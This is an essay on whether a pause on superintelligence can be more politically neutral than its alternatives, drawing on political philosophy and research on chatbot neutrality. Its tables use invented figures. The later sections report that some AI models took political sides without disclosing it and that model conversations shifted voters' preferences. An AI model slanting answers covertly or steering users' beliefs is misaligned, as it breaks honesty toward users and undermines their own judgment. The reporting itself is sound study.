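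He uses two marriages to show why all three matter. In the first, a religious wife persuades her atheist husband to send their child to a religious school because the teaching is good, but she secretly hopes that the child will become religious. Her aim is not neutral, although her stated reason is. In the second, the couple decide everything on grounds both accept, yet the decisions always happen to suit the husband. Neither couple is really acting together, although a test of reasons alone would suggest that they are.

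Sometimes one policy is more neutral than another in its reasons, aims and effects. A government that halts AI development purely for safety has neutral reasons and aims, though the effects are uneven. A government that hands the future to a utilitarian AI because it believes utilitarianism and wants it to prevail does badly on all three. Comparing the halt with unrestricted development is harder. Officials may permit development to protect commercial freedom, without trying to promote any conception of the good. The two policies may then be about equally neutral in reasons and aims, and differ only in whom they disadvantage.

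Tahzib gives no rule for weighing the dimensions when they conflict, and suspects there is no general one. He suggests deciding by asking why neutrality matters. If it matters because respecting people requires giving them reasons they can accept, as Larmore thinks, justification will count most. If it matters because it keeps the peace, effects and aims count too, since people also resent laws that ruin their way of life and legislators who secretly intended to ruin it. But supporters and opponents of a halt may also disagree about why neutrality matters.

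Tahzib also leaves open what counts as an advantage. He is sceptical of measuring it only by how well people's lives go, because the state might then owe more to anyone with expensive tastes.

### An ideal that still guides action

In *Identity Claims*, Balint (2015) treats neutrality as an ideal that no state can fully realise but that can still guide policy. He compares it to democracy, since no country meets any theorist's full standard, yet people can still criticise a country for falling short and say what would bring it closer. Neutrality derives from other values, especially people's freedom to live as they see fit, so a government may depart from it for a good reason, but only as far as that reason requires. For example, a country may need a common language, but it doesn't need to punish people for speaking regional dialects, as France did in the nineteenth century.

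Balint ranks three marriage policies by how neutral they are. A state that recognises only marriages between men and women is the least neutral. One that also recognises same-sex marriages is more neutral, and one that leaves marriage to private groups and registers partnerships of any kind is more neutral still. Each step excludes fewer relationships, so we can rank the policies without deciding how much each relationship matters. But couples who want the state to honour marriage lose that recognition at the last step. The ranking holds for access to legal status but may not hold for symbolic recognition.

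The list of conceptions also changes over time. Making Sunday the day of rest may be neutral in a country where everyone belongs to one of several Christian denominations. It stops being neutral when people who rest on Friday or Saturday arrive, even if the law stays the same. Similarly, comparing a thirty-year pause with its alternatives once, at the start, would not be enough. By the end, some adults would have grown up with AI companions and might hold views of a good life that nobody holds now.

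### An invented case with four conceptions

Suppose forecasters agree on how three policies would affect four conceptions of the good. Conception A belongs to believers who want no superintelligence, B to people who hope to merge with machines, C to conservationists, and D to a movement that wants an AI to enforce its creed everywhere. The table gives invented effects in points of success relative to the present.

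| Policy | A | B | C | D | Range | Standard deviation | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | +10 | −30 | 0 | −10 | 40 | 14.8 | 30 |
| Unrestricted development | −20 | +25 | −20 | +25 | 45 | 22.5 | 20 |
| Lock-in of D | −40 | −40 | −40 | +60 | 100 | 43.3 | 40 |

The pause is more neutral than lock-in on all three measures. It is also more neutral than unrestricted development on range and standard deviation, but less neutral on largest loss, because B loses 30 points under the pause and nobody loses more than 20 under unrestricted development. Which of these two policies is more neutral therefore depends on the measure. The largest loss seems the better guide if a big enough loss would end a way of life. Someone who worries that one conception will come to dominate the rest has more reason to use the range or standard deviation.

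Now measure everything from unrestricted development instead. This means subtracting the second row from each of the others.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Range | Standard deviation | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | +30 | −55 | +20 | −35 | 85 | 35.9 | 55 |
| Unrestricted development | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock-in of D | −20 | −65 | −20 | +35 | 100 | 35.4 | 65 |

Unrestricted development is now the baseline, so it is perfectly neutral by definition. Lock-in scores slightly better than the pause on standard deviation, although the pause still scores better on range and largest loss. Half of what A and C lose under lock-in no longer counts, because they would have lost it under unrestricted development anyway. But everything that B and D would have gained under unrestricted development now counts as a loss under the pause.

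This second baseline is the natural one for measuring what a pause does, since development may well continue without restriction if nobody adopts one. But it can't be used to compare the neutrality of policies when doing nothing is one of them, because doing nothing would always rank as the most neutral. That comparison needs a baseline that is not one of the policies compared.

A suitable baseline is hard to find. Tahzib points out that in a country that is 60 per cent Christian, 25 per cent atheist, 5 per cent Muslim and 2 per cent Hindu, a baseline of equal numbers would oddly require the state to make the groups the same size. Keeping the present percentages would entrench whatever past favouritism produced them. A baseline of fair opportunity avoids both results, but he worries that fairness would then provide all the moral justification and make neutrality redundant. Patten's followers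 could accept that, since they already think neutrality rests on fairness.

A new baseline changes the rankings only if it treats the conceptions unequally, so the disagreement matters less than it might seem. If every conception would do 20 points better in the new baseline, every effect falls by 20 and the order on all three measures stays the same. If rival baselines do treat conceptions unequally, a supporter can calculate the results from each and claim only those that hold from all of them. In this case, the pause has a smaller range and a smaller largest loss than lock-in from both baselines, so she could claim both results.

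The list of conceptions can have an even larger effect. On Patten's view, D has no claim to neutral treatment. But if the forecasters therefore drop D from the first table, each remaining conception loses 40 points under lock-in, so the range is zero. By that measure, a permanent tyranny is neutral among its victims. A measure of spread therefore has to include the winners, even if they have no claim to neutral treatment.

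Dividing a conception in two can also change the result. If D consists of two denominations with identical scores, the standard deviations from the second baseline become 33.6 for the pause and 38.0 for lock-in, so the pause again ranks as more neutral. Adding a duplicate doesn't change the range or the largest loss. Weighting each conception by its number of followers would also remove this problem, but then a small sect could lose everything with little effect on the result.

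### Chosen comparators and incomplete rankings

Almost any policy looks neutral compared with a permanent tyranny, so a supporter who compares a pause only with lock-in has shown very little. A fair comparison includes what opponents want, which is usually faster development rather than lock-in, and the closest variants of the policy. Suppose a pause could exempt research on brain implants without making superintelligence more likely, and the exemption halved B's loss to 15. Measured from the present state, the range would fall to 25, the standard deviation to 9.6 and the largest loss to 15. This version would beat unrestricted development on all three measures, and the original pause would have burdened B more than necessary.

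Another objection is that many comparisons will have no winner. The pause and unrestricted development each do better on some measure, and even those results assume that a point of success is worth the same for a believer as for a conservationist. If the forecasters can only say which policy is best for each conception, they will find no policy that is best for all, because the pause is best for A and C, unrestricted development for B and lock-in for D.

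*Embracing Contradiction* argues that researchers should keep conflicting measures of an ideal side by side, because each may express what some group means by it, and dropping one would leave that group out. Its clearest example is fairness in prediction. Suppose a program flags people for possible fraud. A result by Chouldechova connects its error rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

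Here p is the share of a group who commit fraud, and PPV is the share of flagged people who committed it. FNR is the share of fraudsters the program misses, and FPR is the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. Suppose PPV is 80 per cent and FNR is 20 per cent in two groups. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second commit fraud, the program flags 20 per cent of innocent people in the first group and 5 per cent in the second. The groups are therefore equal on two measures of fairness, PPV and FNR, but FPR is four times as high in the first group.

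Perfect fairness on every measure is therefore impossible here, but researchers who allowed small disparities found many models that came close on several measures at once, in tests on 18 real datasets. That is encouraging for comparative neutrality, since a policy might also come close on several measures without being perfect on any. But developers can train thousands of models and look for a good compromise, while governments may have only a few workable treaties to choose from.

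An incomplete ranking is still useful. Starting from the present state, lock-in is less neutral than both other policies on every measure, so governments can reject it on grounds of neutrality without settling which measure is best. Neutrality doesn't determine the choice between the pause and unrestricted development, so governments that choose the pause need a further reason, such as safety.

### The theorem of the second best

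In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a result that poses a problem for any argument for getting closer to an ideal. If the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, meeting the others is no longer generally the best course, and meeting more of them can make things worse. For example, a perfectly competitive market has no monopolies and no unpaid costs from pollution. If a government can't stop factories polluting, breaking up a monopoly that runs them may increase production and therefore pollution.

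The same thing can happen with neutrality. The exemption for brain implants singles out one group's project, so a critic might want to remove it to make the treaty treat everyone alike. But the pause burdens B more than anyone else, and the exemption partly offsets that partiality. Removing it would raise the range from 25 back to 40, making the overall effects less equal.

The theorem therefore counts against judging a treaty clause by clause, because one clause can become more neutral without the whole treaty becoming more neutral. This objection doesn't apply in the same way to measuring the effects of a whole policy, since such measurements already include how its clauses interact.

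A policy can also be more neutral without being better. A law that took 50 points from each of the four conceptions would be the most neutral of all by range, and also the worst for every one of them. Balint can explain why nobody should want it. If neutrality matters because it lets people live as they see fit, there is nothing good about a law that equally prevents all of them from doing so. Showing that a pause is more neutral than its rivals gives one reason for it, which other reasons can outweigh.

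### How AI researchers approximate political neutrality

AI developers face a smaller version of the same problem when users ask chatbots about politics. Fisher and colleagues argue that no system can be completely neutral. A moderate answer is itself a political position, and saying nothing can help whichever side is already stronger. Training data and the people who rate answers also introduce bias. Even a system that is neutral on average will sometimes give a slanted answer, because it generates text partly by chance.

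They therefore propose eight approximations and judge each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control over what to see. Some apply to a single answer, others to the behaviour of a whole system, and one to all the systems people can use.

| Technique | What happens | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | It gives related information without answering | Clarity, user control |
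| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It answers and labels the answer's bias | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers everyone in the same way | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own bias | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the system's biases | Safety, fairness |
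| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems with different biases | Safety, clarity |

This ranking is also incomplete. Uniform neutrality keeps every quality that refusal or avoidance keeps and adds one more, so it ranks above both on these criteria. It doesn't rank above pluralism, which gives users more control. Fairness, which Fisher and colleagues define as impartial treatment of all viewpoints, is the only criterion that measures neutrality directly, and three of the eight techniques lack it. Even uniform neutrality can be one-sided, as they acknowledge. A party that delivers the same leaflet to every home, for example, treats all the residents alike while promoting only its own views.

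They also tested how several models behaved. They had first decided that the models should answer questions about voting and universal human rights directly, refuse harmful requests, and present several views on disputed political topics. OpenAI's GPT-4o came closest. It presented several views on 99.3 per cent of the questions about political opinions and refused every harmful request. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more cautious, and presented several views on 68.8 per cent of the human rights questions. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing it on about 21 per cent of the political questions, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so on 8.1 per cent. Companies have since replaced all of these models.

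GPT-4o also did the grading, and two human checkers agreed with a sample of its labels only 75 per cent of the time, so small differences between the models mean little. The scores also depend on where Fisher and colleagues drew the boundary of legitimate disagreement. Claude lost marks for treating human rights as debatable. Most people would probably agree with that penalty, but it depends on a judgment about which conceptions belong on the list, and someone who rejects universal rights would score the models differently.

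Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, has the parties to a dispute judge an AI's answers. Under his standard of "maximum equal approval", researchers ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. People can approve an answer even if they would have written something else. The best answer has the highest approval rate that is equal across the sides. An answer approved by 55 per cent of both sides is therefore better than one approved by 20 per cent of both, or one approved by 80 per cent of one side and 30 per cent of the other. On a bitter dispute such as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, Stray thinks even the best answer might reach only 20 per cent on each side.

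Taken strictly, Stray's demand for equal approval has the same flaw as the range. An answer approved by 60 per cent of one side and 70 per cent of the other would lose to the one approved by 55 per cent of both, even though both sides like the first answer better. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. On that wording the first answer wins, since at least 60 per cent of each side approves of it. This seems the better rule, because it depends on the approval of the least satisfied side and doesn't penalise an answer for pleasing the other side more.

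Stray rejects training a system to have no effect on what people believe. He cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with several models moved voters up to two percentage points towards Joe Biden. A developer could train a model until such shifts disappeared. But this would train it to keep anyone from changing their mind, and it might hide good arguments or lie to do so. Stray thinks a shift may be legitimate if people heard better arguments, but not if the system left out important facts.

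His method still requires someone to decide who the sides are. He would include positions that many people hold, or that matter to many people, and treat them equally whatever their size. That protects minorities, but it also gives people a reason to present one movement as several.

### Applying these methods to a treaty

A chatbot can set out both sides in one answer, but a government can't both halt superintelligence and let it go ahead. The government can use pluralism only in explaining its decision. Diversity is possible for some interim rules, since one country could allow AI tutors while another bans them. It wouldn't work for superintelligence, because a single project could change the future for everyone.

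Transparency is easier to transfer from AI systems to treaties. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that would list an AI system's leanings and their sources. A treaty could similarly have an annex that forecasts its effects on each conception of the good, using more than one baseline and more than one measure. The annex would let people check a claim that the treaty is more neutral than the alternatives, though it wouldn't make the treaty itself any more neutral.

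Governments could also adapt Stray's survey. They could show several drafts to followers of each conception, ask whether each draft takes fair account of what they would lose, and prefer the one whose least satisfied group approves most. This would test how acceptable people find the reasons and terms, but it wouldn't measure the effects. A patient might agree that a treaty describes his loss fairly and still die because of the treaty. People would also have more reason to answer strategically than when they rate a chatbot, since a group could withhold approval to win an exemption. Nobody can survey people who haven't been born, whose choices a pause is partly meant to protect.

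Stray's objection to zero persuasion is also a reason for the points in the invented case to measure how easily people can live by the conception they hold, rather than how many followers each conception has. If the points measured numbers of followers, a government that wanted a perfectly neutral pause would have to stop people converting or losing their faith while it lasted. If a church shrinks during a pause because its members have heard better arguments, the government hasn't taken a side against it, but it would have if it had closed the church's schools.
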